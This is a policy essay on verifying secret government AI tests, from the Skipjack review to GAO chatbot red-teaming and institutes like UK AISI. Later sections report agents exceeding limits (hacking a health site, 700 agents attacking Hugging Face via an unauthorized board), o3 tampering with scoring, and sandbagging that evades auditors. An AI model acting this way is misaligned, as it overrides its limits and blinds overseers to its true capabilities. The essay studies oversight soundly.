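In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that NSA had designed and kept secret. Because the secrecy prevented cryptographers from checking the cipher, the government offered to show the details to outside experts, who would publish their findings.

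NIST invited 11 people to review the Skipjack cipher, on condition that they get a clearance and agree not to reveal how it worked. Five accepted, from Sandia (a government weapons laboratory), Georgetown University and three technology companies. They held two three-day meetings, worked separately in between, and reported 37 days after they first met. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. They also found no significant risk of a shortcut, and said that the cipher's strength didn't depend on its secrecy.

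Anyone could check the first finding with arithmetic. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits and DES keys had 56, so a full search would take 2^24 times as much work. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, breaking Skipjack becomes as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993 after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.

The finding about shortcuts required much more trust. The panel said it had no time for an evaluation on the scale of NSA's own, which would have taken many person-years. It mainly reviewed how NSA had designed and tested the cipher. It also ran some tests itself, but on an NSA computer and with help from NSA staff. The panel would therefore probably have missed any weakness that NSA's evaluators had overlooked.

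The government published Skipjack in June 1998, which let outsiders examine the cipher themselves. Within about a week, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) described a fast attack on a version that left out three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which are simple steps that combine strings of bits. Nobody has published a practical shortcut against the complete cipher, so the panel's conclusion has held up. But the margin of safety may have been smaller than readers of the panel's report would have guessed.

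A review like this needs only a few experts for a few weeks. The main difficulty is finding experts whom sceptics will believe. For example, one panel member, David Maher, was working on an AT&T telephone that used the chip. Accepting a clearance would also have limited what experts could say afterwards, and some of those who declined may have been the ones whose approval would have counted most.

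### A flaw in the part left for later

The panel knew that the cipher was only one component of the system. NSA staff also briefed the panel on the law enforcement access field, a block of data that carried an encrypted copy of each call's key for the police. The panel left its judgement on this and other components for a later report.

Matt Blaze, another AT&T employee, examined the field in 1994 without a clearance. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that NSA gave him a card containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish what he found. The field's details were classified, so he fed the card altered data to see what it would accept. The only protection against a false field was a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to detect errors, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could find a false one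 by trial and error and keep the strong encryption while leaving the police with a useless key.

The government disputed how much this mattered. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that users' calls were as private as before, and that the 28 minutes Blaze mentioned would be far too long to wait before a phone call. It added that the designers had known a determined user could defeat the feature and had accepted this. That may be true, but the public learned of the weakness only after Blaze found it.

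A clean report from a cleared panel covers only what the panel examined, and readers can easily miss that limit in a headline like "experts approve secret cipher". Blaze also showed that someone with a working device and no secret documents can find a serious problem. Uncleared engineers could do something similar for a classified AI test. NNSA could give them its testing software with harmless chemistry or engineering questions in place of the secret ones, and they could check whether the software gave the model enough time, attempts and tools.

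A later panel had a more varied membership. In 1996, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study of encryption policy. Thirteen of its members had clearances and examined the classified arguments. They rejected the claim that secrecy made a useful public debate impossible. According to Nextgov's *NRC report urges shift in info security policies* (1996), the members included a retired NSA deputy director, Ann Caracristi, and the report recommended encouraging widespread encryption, contrary to the administration's policy. (NRC here means the council, not the nuclear regulator.)

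Outsiders learned more from that result than from the Skipjack review. A panel that reads the secret evidence and still disagrees with the government is unlikely to have been too deferential. When former insiders and outside critics agree, readers can give their conclusion more weight than one from five experts who already shared NSA's view.

### A research centre as the second reader

A temporary panel can't check every new model. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu for a permanent assessor of NSA's cyber testing. The Defense Department would appoint some of the federally funded research and development centres to this role. These are non-profit or university-run organisations that work mostly for a government sponsor. Liu names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the Center for Communications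 and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and a MITRE centre.

Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies approve them. She accepts that another assessor would add time and expense but considers both manageable, because these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

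FedRAMP is an imperfect comparison because its security requirements are public. A cloud company that fails an assessment can read the requirement and argue that the assessor misunderstood it. Under Liu's proposal, an outsider would learn only that a centre had examined a secret standard and found it adequate, and only if the centre could publish its conclusion.

The proposal also describes the centres as assessing both the standards and developers' models. These jobs are very different. A centre that runs models through NSA's benchmark would catch mistakes in individual scores, but only a centre that examines the benchmark itself could find that NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place.

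Liu argues that the centres would be independent because their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. That resolves the worry about developers, but the main worry about this benchmark concerns NSA. NSA is part of the Defense Department and sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list. The same institute hosted both meetings of the Skipjack panel.

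A separate paper on such centres, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, says that a long partnership with a sponsor "ensures alignment with government priorities" and that the centres' independent status allows objective analysis. Both can be true of most technical work, but they are harder to combine when objective analysis shows that the sponsor has made an embarrassing mistake.

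A centre with close ties to NSA could still find faulty questions or a badly configured model, but a centre with a different sponsor could better check whether NSA had moved the threshold to suit itself. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also federally funded research centres, and several have strong computer security groups.

Nuclear tests are harder to arrange this way, because nearly everyone qualified to judge a weapons question works for a laboratory that NNSA funds. Livermore could check work done at Los Alamos, or the reverse. The two laboratories have competed for decades and already review each other's assessments of weapons in the stockpile. Both depend on NNSA for funding, but their rivalry would probably motivate each to look for the other's mistakes.

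### Congress, auditors and the courts

Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify how much of NSA's benchmark Congress or its auditors may see. It doesn't change their existing powers, which are considerable.

Members of Congress are entitled to classified information by their office and don't need clearances, but their staff do. The law requires agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, and the armed services committees oversee NNSA. A committee could therefore ask for the benchmark, the threshold and the results in a closed meeting. But it would have to think to ask, and few members could judge a test of hacking ability without expert staff.

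A member of Congress who finds a problem may not be free to explain it. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. Most people found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Wyden's warning was accurate, but until then voters couldn't tell whether he was exaggerating.

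The GAO has more time and technical staff than a committee, and a legal right to most agency records. Many of its auditors have clearances, and they have already examined the nuclear regulator's secret design basis threat. The GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records concern activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An audit of NNSA's nuclear tests should therefore be easier than an audit of NSA's benchmark.

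An auditor can be useful without being better at hacking than NSA. It could check whether NSA changed its threshold after hearing from developers, and publish the answer without revealing any of the questions.

A lawsuit by a private group can force the government to release some records, but not necessarily the most important ones. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the White House's framework for testing models. By mid-September 2026 the government had handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents.

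### GAO's test of four chatbots

At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the GAO tested chatbots itself in spring 2026, without telling the companies that make them. Its method shows how an agency can report on a dangerous test without publishing anything dangerous. The GAO released its findings on 18 November.

According to MeriTalk, investigators used surveys and web traffic data to choose four widely used American services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bomb attack and two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electricity grid. Safeguards responded on all four services, but the investigators overcame them each time.

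All four AI services provided information that could help an attacker, each in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Investigators checked the plans the services produced through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that they were largely viable. GAO withheld the prompts and the methods used to bypass the safeguards, and didn't say which service produced which plan.

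The investigators succeeded in all four attempts, which is informative even though the sample is tiny. If their chance of success had been 47% on each service, they would have succeeded on all four only about one time in twenty. So safeguards of that kind probably failed about half the time or more against a determined team with a few hours to work.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* adds that one company reviewed the more than 300 prompts its model had received. The company said the model answered about a third harmlessly, refused a third, and redirected the rest towards something safer. Even a low failure rate matters, because an attacker can keep trying. If a safeguard fails on 1% of prompts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 300 prompts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

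The test is much weaker evidence about uplift. The GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the services had turned it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Anthropic correctly objected that the test couldn't measure uplift because the GAO hadn't checked what people could do without a model. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so readers can't tell how much came from the models. OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where some of the details came from.

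The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results didn't support comparisons between services. All four companies said their products had improved since the test. OpenAI took the prompts behind three of the answers it considered unacceptable and tried them on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused them. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said paid American accounts like the GAO's carry less risk than free or foreign ones, and that it moderates them differently. Google pointed to its own pre-launch checks and its rules against dangerous uses.

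This exchange was possible because the GAO had described its design. Anthropic could tell that there was no comparison group without seeing the plans, and so can anyone else. The GAO could fix the problem by giving the same scenarios to a second team that had only a search engine. Nobody can make a similar suggestion about NNSA's tests of Claude, because NNSA and Anthropic haven't said whether those tests had a comparison group.

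Readers still have to trust the GAO's experts on whether the plans would have worked. A developer could also dismiss a single test as out of date, as OpenAI's check of the newer model suggests, so an auditor would need to repeat the test regularly. Hassan will chair the Senate homeland security committee in the new Congress and has promised an early hearing on AI, so she will be well placed to request another test.

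### What a good report includes

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a set of 28 criteria for reporting automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A report should give the number of questions, an example question, who graded the answers and how often the graders agreed, the exact model and its safeguards, and the uncertainty in the score. It should also include any notable disagreement about what the result means, and what result would have shown the conclusion to be wrong.

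Such details can change what a score means. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI asked for one correct option per question, but the test's designers recommend asking for all the correct ones, which is harder. When the designers tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show the difference.

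Reed and colleagues compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's reports on three models from spring 2025 with the 23 applicable criteria in a standard. Sixteen of the criteria were each met, wholly or partly, by at least one report, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. For example, none gave a sample question or a result that would have disproved its conclusions. The reports came out before the standard, so later ones may be better.

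Following the standard takes little work, since a developer mostly needs to write down what its testers already know. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave out dangerous details, show them to an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

That works well for a developer's own tests, but it becomes circular if the evidence came from the government. If NNSA wrote the questions and graded the answers, a statement from NNSA that the test was sound adds nothing. A second laboratory or a cleared panel would have to vouch for the test. The standard also covers only automated question sets, so it would need to be extended to cover a year of specialists trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude.

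A developer can also submit its model to a test whose questions it never sees. In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation, which runs models on withheld data in a closed system. Like the private questions in DualChem, the withheld data can't leak into a model's training. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside organisations can contribute questions and learn how leading models score on them, and developers learn how their models compare with others.

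The first tasks concern images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet provide evidence about weapons. But uncleared physicists could contribute harmless questions on nuclear engineering. If scores on those questions jumped between two models while NNSA reported no change on its secret test, the physicists would have good reason to ask why. The difference wouldn't prove an error, because a model can improve at textbook engineering without getting better at weapons.

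### A one-page statement

An agency could combine several of these methods on one page. The table shows what NNSA might publish about an imaginary Model B. The third column is an informed guess at what a classification officer, the official who decides what must stay secret, would remove.

| Entry | Imaginary statement | What an officer might strike |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model B, near-final version, safeguards off | Nothing |
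| Conditions | Three attempts per question, with calculation software, finished six weeks before release | Probably nothing |
| Questions | 120, all written before the test | Any list of topics |
| Judges | Eight weapons specialists, with two grading each answer separately | Their names |
| Agreement | 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect | The raw percentage, if included |
| Result | Between a quarter and a half of the answers would help a builder | The exact score, and perhaps the band until safeguards are ready |
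| Comparison | Physicists with a search engine but no model scored below a quarter | Possibly the whole entry |
| Change | Up one band from Model A on the same questions, by more than chance would explain | Possibly the whole entry until safeguards are ready |
| Outside check | A second laboratory regraded every answer and reached the same band | Nothing |
| Dissent | One of the eight judges thought the questions too narrow | The reason |

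Suppose the secret score is 54 out of 120, or 45%. That is exact for these questions, but people care about how the model would do on similar ones. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that NIST treats these as two different measures. With 120 questions, the usual 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy on similar questions is about 36% to 54%, so the agency should add that the model might score slightly above half on a new set.

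Bands can also exaggerate a small change or hide a large one. A rise from 29 correct answers to 31 would move a model up one band, and so would a rise from 1 to 59, so the statement needs to include whether the change was larger than chance would explain.

The agreement figure is a less obvious way to reveal the exact score. Suppose two judges agree on 80% of the answers, and each marks 45% of them as useful. If they marked at random, they would still agree on 0.45² + 0.55², or 50.5%. The agreement figure corrected for chance is therefore (80 − 50.5) / (100 − 50.5), or 0.596. If an agency published both the 80% and the 0.596, a reader could work back to the 50.5%, which is possible only if the judges each marked 45% or 55% as useful. The band rules out 55%, so an officer who removed the exact score but left in both agreement figures would still reveal that it was 45%.

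The comparison with physicists is the most useful entry for judging uplift, but probably the hardest to get approved, because it gives some indication of how far public sources can take someone. The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent for approving it, since the government afterwards treated as unclassified the fact that three physicists had succeeded using only public sources.

Readers can't confirm that NNSA wrote the questions before the test, but the agency could make this provable later. Before the test, it would combine the questions with a long random number, run the result through a standard hash function, and publish the short code that comes out. Nobody could work out the questions from the code. If NNSA changed even one word afterwards, the code would no longer match, and a cleared auditor could detect this in minutes. This takes almost no effort, but it can't show whether the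 questions were good.

The judge's dissent would go in a classified annex, where a committee or an auditor could read the reasons. Readers of the public version would at least learn that the judge objected to the questions rather than the grading. A cautious officer might remove even that, since it suggests that the test missed something, and readers would then learn only that one judge in eight disagreed.

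## Risks on which governments have no expertise to set against developers

Classified government knowledge is a useful check on AI developers' capability thresholds only for risks that the government has assessed itself. On nuclear weapons, a government can draw on decades of secret work. But developers also track risks that no weapons laboratory has studied, and the best evidence on some of these is in the companies' own records.

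### Four questions for each risk

Four questions help find the gaps:

1. Did a state agency work on the problem before AI?
2. Does the agency know something that developers don't?
3. Can it test models itself?
4. Has it done so?

An agency that has special knowledge of a risk but cannot test models needs access to them. An agency that can test models but has no special knowledge has to do research, as a university would. If no agency has either, the public can rely only on what the developer says. These questions don't cover whether an agency can act on what it finds, because that depends on the law.

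The table gives approximate answers for the United States and Britain.

| Risk | Worked on it before AI? | Knows something developers don't? | Can test models itself? | Has it done so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, since the 1940s | Yes, a great deal | Yes, NNSA | Yes, on early Claude models, but unclear for recent ones |
| Radiological attack | Yes | Some, mainly about materials and their security | Probably, NNSA | No public result |
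| Chemical weapons | Yes | Some | Yes, CAISI with other agencies, and UK AISI | Yes in Britain, unclear in the US |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Some, mainly about production and spread | Yes, the same agencies | Yes, with few published results |
| Cyber attack and cryptography | Yes | Yes, about targets, adversaries and probably methods | Yes, NSA, CAISI and UK AISI | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes, as propaganda | Little that anyone has measured | Yes, UK AISI | Yes, and it published the results |
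| Automation of AI research | No | No | Only in part | Only related skills, such as software development |
| Models that deceive or exceed their instructions | No, though computer security comes close | About containing them, but hardly about why they do it | Yes, with developers' help | Yes, mainly UK AISI |

The first two columns mostly separate old dangers from new ones. The last two depend more on money and access, so a government can have a useful test for persuasion but no public one for radiological attack. Governments know which radiation sources are missing and how well their owners guard the rest, but the clearest public evidence about a model's radiological risk comes from the contractor that Amazon hired.

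### When the companies inform the codebreakers

Cryptography should be one of the government's strongest areas of expertise. The NSA has employed mathematicians to make and break codes since 1952, and it knew about the attack that the DES tables resist long before academics published it.

The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, however, acknowledges that the companies made the discoveries behind the encryption warning of 2 December 2026. (ONCD is the Office of the National Cyber Director.) The NSA may already have known about some of the weaknesses, but it would be unlikely to say so publicly.

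One possible source is public. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that experts believe even a quantum computer couldn't solve. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), describes a quantum method that solves some of the problems behind two official standards "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the keys are large enough. In an invented example, the old method takes 2^(n/4) steps for a key of size *n*, and the new one takes 2^(n/5 + 100). They are equally fast at *n* = 2,000. At 3,000 the new method is about a million billion times as fast, and at 1,000 it is slower by the same factor.

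Real keys are on the slow side of that line, so Anthropic saw no practical danger. It still considers the two standards among the strongest available but is now less confident in the type of lattice they use. The other three papers made it more confident in a different type.

Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it. They add that it isn't clear whether the agencies' warning referred to this research, and that the NSA left the lattice standards unchanged. The NSA also didn't say that anyone had broken the older methods it wanted removed.

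Any good mathematician can check Anthropic's papers. The NSA can add information that a mathematician outside government can't, such as which military systems still use a weak method and how much of their traffic adversaries have recorded. The agencies' conclusion that there was no immediate and widespread threat requires that information as well as a theorem.

The agencies reached this conclusion "in consultation with these technology companies". They could hardly have ignored the companies that found the weaknesses, but this meant the companies helped judge how serious their own discoveries were. They had reasons to overstate or understate the danger, since a frightening discovery might impress customers or bring limits on their models. The published statement doesn't separate what the NSA worked out for itself from what the companies told it.

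Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft as well as the leading AI developers, publicly backed the advice to upgrade. One of them, Cloudflare, handles a large share of the world's web traffic. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that he had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", but said he couldn't yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, learned of the matter from the announcement. He told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". So the government and some large companies knew the secret, but at least one academic specialist did not.

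Anthropic made its lattice discoveries with unreleased models. If the voluntary testing scheme leaves out models that a company only uses internally, the NSA would still be well placed to judge the next discovery, but it would depend on the developer to disclose it.

### Measurements only a developer can make

AI models increasingly help build their successors. If they took over most of the work, progress could speed up sharply, and people might understand each new model less well than the last. Developers track this danger, but governments have no past programme whose records would help them estimate it.

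The relevant facts are about how a few companies do their work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public tests can't reveal how much AI is speeding up its own development, so evidence must come from inside companies. Anthropic published some three months later. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index that uses a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, a research group. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. In August, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At AL4, it could do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

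Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work could introduce errors.

A small rating error could matter because the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is a judgement. About 64% of the work was rated AL3 and 26% AL4. If the raters had wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4, the true shares would be about 71% and 19%. The AL4 share would still have risen since February. If AL3 work was already common in February, the same error would have pushed that month's AL4 share well above 1%, so either AL3 work was much rarer then or the raters were more accurate.

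An outside auditor could settle much of this without any secret knowledge. If she rated a random sample of 400 tasks herself and found 26% at AL4, the true share would probably be within about four percentage points of that. She would need to draw the sample from the company's complete list of tasks, because a selective list could skew the result.

OpenAI has also made its own measurements. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. This result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because the two companies measured different things.

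Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index from their own data and that outsiders could validate it. The company also plans to bring in independent evaluators. That would be a big improvement, but Anthropic would still decide whom to admit and what to show them.

Bank supervision offers governments a better model. US regulators station examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal records throughout the year. Their advantage over bankers is a legal right to look and the ability to compare several banks that hide their books from one another, rather than any secret knowledge of banking. An examiner with the same right at AI companies could notice that one company had counted as "leading" what another counted as "collaborating".

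Without that right, a government has to rely on indirect evidence. It can estimate a company's computing capacity from its electricity use or chip purchases, and from that the maximum number of AI agents the company could run. But the same chips can serve customers, train a new model or run 30,000 research agents, the number Anthropic had working on its main internal platform in August.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

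According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Governments know a great deal about human hackers but much less about software that hacks without being told to.

The following month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the action counts as instructed and falls outside the definition. It also defines a near-miss, in which an agent came close to causing such an incident. The advice is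 mainly for organisations that train or test capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

Many of the practices come from ordinary computer security. A developer should give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its connections to an approved list, and be able to shut it down quickly. These precautions work whether the intruder is a person or a program, so governments' decades of experience with them applies well here.

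Other practices deal with problems that a human intruder doesn't pose. National Law Review lists "training-safe recovery" among them. If a developer simply penalises a model for misbehaving during training, the model might learn to hide the behaviour. The agencies therefore want developers to recover in a way that neither reinforces the misconduct nor makes it harder to detect. They also advise investigators to have people verify the key facts, and to cross-check them with a model from a different family, since one from the same family might make the same mistakes.

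NIST itself warned, in a report on a workshop it held in May, that traditional procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* gives some of the reasons. Ordinary monitoring can miss a change in a model's behaviour. Cutting off one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several services. And investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same model can act differently in similar conditions.

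The agencies drew on comments from members of a NIST consortium as well as CAISI's own testing, according to ExecutiveGov. That was sensible, but NNSA told Anthropic what to watch for, whereas on this subject the government had to learn partly from industry before it could give advice.

UK AISI and METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents can work on their own, produce a different kind of evidence by studying what models do. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, sometimes by tampering with the scoring.

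METR also investigated a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had exchanged messages on a board they weren't supposed to have. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. Hugging Face could tell from its own logs that someone had broken in, but finding out what the agents were trying to do required records of their reasoning, which the developer controls.

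UK AISI has tested whether people can detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of its researchers prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably from their answers, because a sandbagging model could imitate a weaker one. The most promising method was training each model a little further on correct examples, which consistently brought back the hidden ability. But this sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

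That result matters for every other row of the table. If a model hid its knowledge of physics, NNSA's specialists would see only poor answers, and their secret knowledge wouldn't help them notice. A government could be the world's best judge of nuclear weapons and still clear a dangerous model because it lacked expertise in detecting hidden capabilities, a subject with no secret literature. There is no public evidence that a model has fooled NNSA this way, but NNSA's results would look clean if one had.

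Governments could eventually learn things about these risks that no single developer knows. Under the October practices, companies are asked to voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA. In a similar system that began in 1976, American pilots report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, and safety experts look for patterns that no single airline would see. NASA runs the system partly because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to their own regulator. AI developers may be just as reluctant to report to the NSA and, after the June export controls, to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

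### Persuasion, studied in the open

No government has secret results from controlled experiments on what happens when millions of people argue with a chatbot. Governments have used propaganda for centuries, and their intelligence agencies track foreign campaigns, but they can know who runs a campaign without knowing how many people it persuades.

UK AISI ran the experiments itself. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. They measured how much people agreed with a statement before and after the conversation, then compared the changes with those in a control group.

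Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and giving it a better prompt increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. A developer that tested only its standard model could badly underestimate how persuasive the model would be if a political campaign trained it further. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

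The experiments have an obvious limit: the researchers paid people to take part, whereas an unpaid voter can close the window. But the researchers published their methods, so any university with enough money can rerun the study with volunteers who are free to leave. Outsiders can therefore test the reasons for the institute's conclusion without a security clearance, which is the condition hardest for secret tests to meet.

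Better evidence doesn't by itself lead a developer to set a threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and now handles it mainly through its usage rules. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. The institute's findings could help DeepMind decide where to set that threshold, but OpenAI's framework no longer has a persuasion threshold to adjust.

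The United States has given up some of its older expertise on influence campaigns. In 2025 it disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation. Their staff knew how real campaigns worked, though they were not experts on AI models. Their knowledge would help an institute that measures persuasion in the laboratory.

### What a new institute can build, and what limits it

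The British research is good evidence that old secrets aren't essential. The government created the forerunner of UK AISI in 2023 with nothing inherited from a weapons programme, and within about two years it had published some of the best work on persuasion and sandbagging. Everyone started studying the new risks at roughly the same time, so a well-run public institute only has to make up a few years.

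Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, far more than CAISI gets. In the October 2026 Budget, Britain promised the institute another £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that a further £40 million will pay for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The unit could run Britain's own version of METR's investigation, provided developers hand over the records. The United States has published advice for developers but hasn't announced a comparable team.

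Pay is a harder problem. UK AISI has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service, and the main US federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000. Leading AI companies can offer senior researchers several times either figure. Some people accept the lower pay because they believe in the work, and UK AISI's research director, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring from developers is the fastest way to gain knowledge of the models, though the recruits may bring some of the developers' blind spots.

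Even a well-funded institute is limited by the access a developer gives it. The most promising method for exposing sandbagging requires permission to train the model further, which an institute doesn't have if the developer offers only a chat window. An institute that sees a model for three weeks also can't watch its behaviour develop over months of training, as the developer can. That history may be the most important evidence for some questions about deception, such as whether a model started hiding its mistakes after a particular change.

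Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on developers in a similar way. The £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic may contribute consists of model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. Credits are useful for research but can't pay salaries, and the lab couldn't use them with another supplier if its relationship with the developer broke down. Google DeepMind will also contribute expertise, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

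New institutes can supply independent research on new risks, as the British one already does. But they are much less able to see what happens inside a company, where the evidence on automated research is. More staff wouldn't solve that problem without a right to inspect the company's records.

### Countries without weapons programmes

Most governments have none of the secret nuclear knowledge that the United States has. In 2024, ten governments and blocs founded an international network of AI safety institutes. Only three of them, the United States, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. Regulators in Japan, Canada or Kenya can test for themselves how well a model hacks or persuades, but on nuclear weapon design they have to rely on the developer, an ally or their own reading of public sources.

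The American Atomic Energy Act lets the government share Restricted Data on weapon design only with a country that has already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. Congress added that exception in 1958, and Britain has exchanged designs with the United States under a treaty ever since. Other allies and NATO can receive narrower information, for purposes such as defence planning and training. An ally that has never built a bomb therefore can't get from the United States the detailed design information that would help it grade a model's answers.

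The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is another reason for caution, because it forbids nuclear powers to help other states make a bomb. A grading guide for a test of AI models would contain much the same information as such help, even though the test has a different purpose.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman described how American officials had secretly helped France's nuclear programme in the 1970s. French scientists explained their plans, and the Americans indicated whether those plans were on the right track. A US laboratory that graded an ally's test questions one at a time would be doing something similar.

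Nuclear inspectors have found a way around part of this problem. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it had documents on how to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has staff from many countries, assigned inspectors from nuclear weapons states to examine them, and the documents then went to the United States under seal. The IAEA could therefore report on what Libya had without teaching its other inspectors how to build a bomb. A group of AI regulators could similarly appoint a few British, French or American specialists, though the other regulators would have to trust them.

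The European Union has the widest gap between power and knowledge. Under its AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. The European Commission, which includes the office, can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. NNSA knows far more about nuclear weapons but has no comparable power over a model's release. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the EU has formal authority, but on nuclear weapons it may end up approving whatever the developer proposes.

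France has nuclear weapons and could help. But EU treaties let a member state withhold information when it considers disclosure harmful to its essential security interests, so the AI Office can only ask for it. France set up an AI evaluation institute in early 2025, but its founding members specialised in cybersecurity, computer science, measurement and digital regulation, and did not include the agency that designs France's warheads.

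The office will also have trouble using American findings. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, asks developers to send the office a report on each model's risks. Developers should remove only what national security law requires them to. If a classified warning from NNSA persuaded Anthropic to delay a model, the company might have to remove the explanation from its report.

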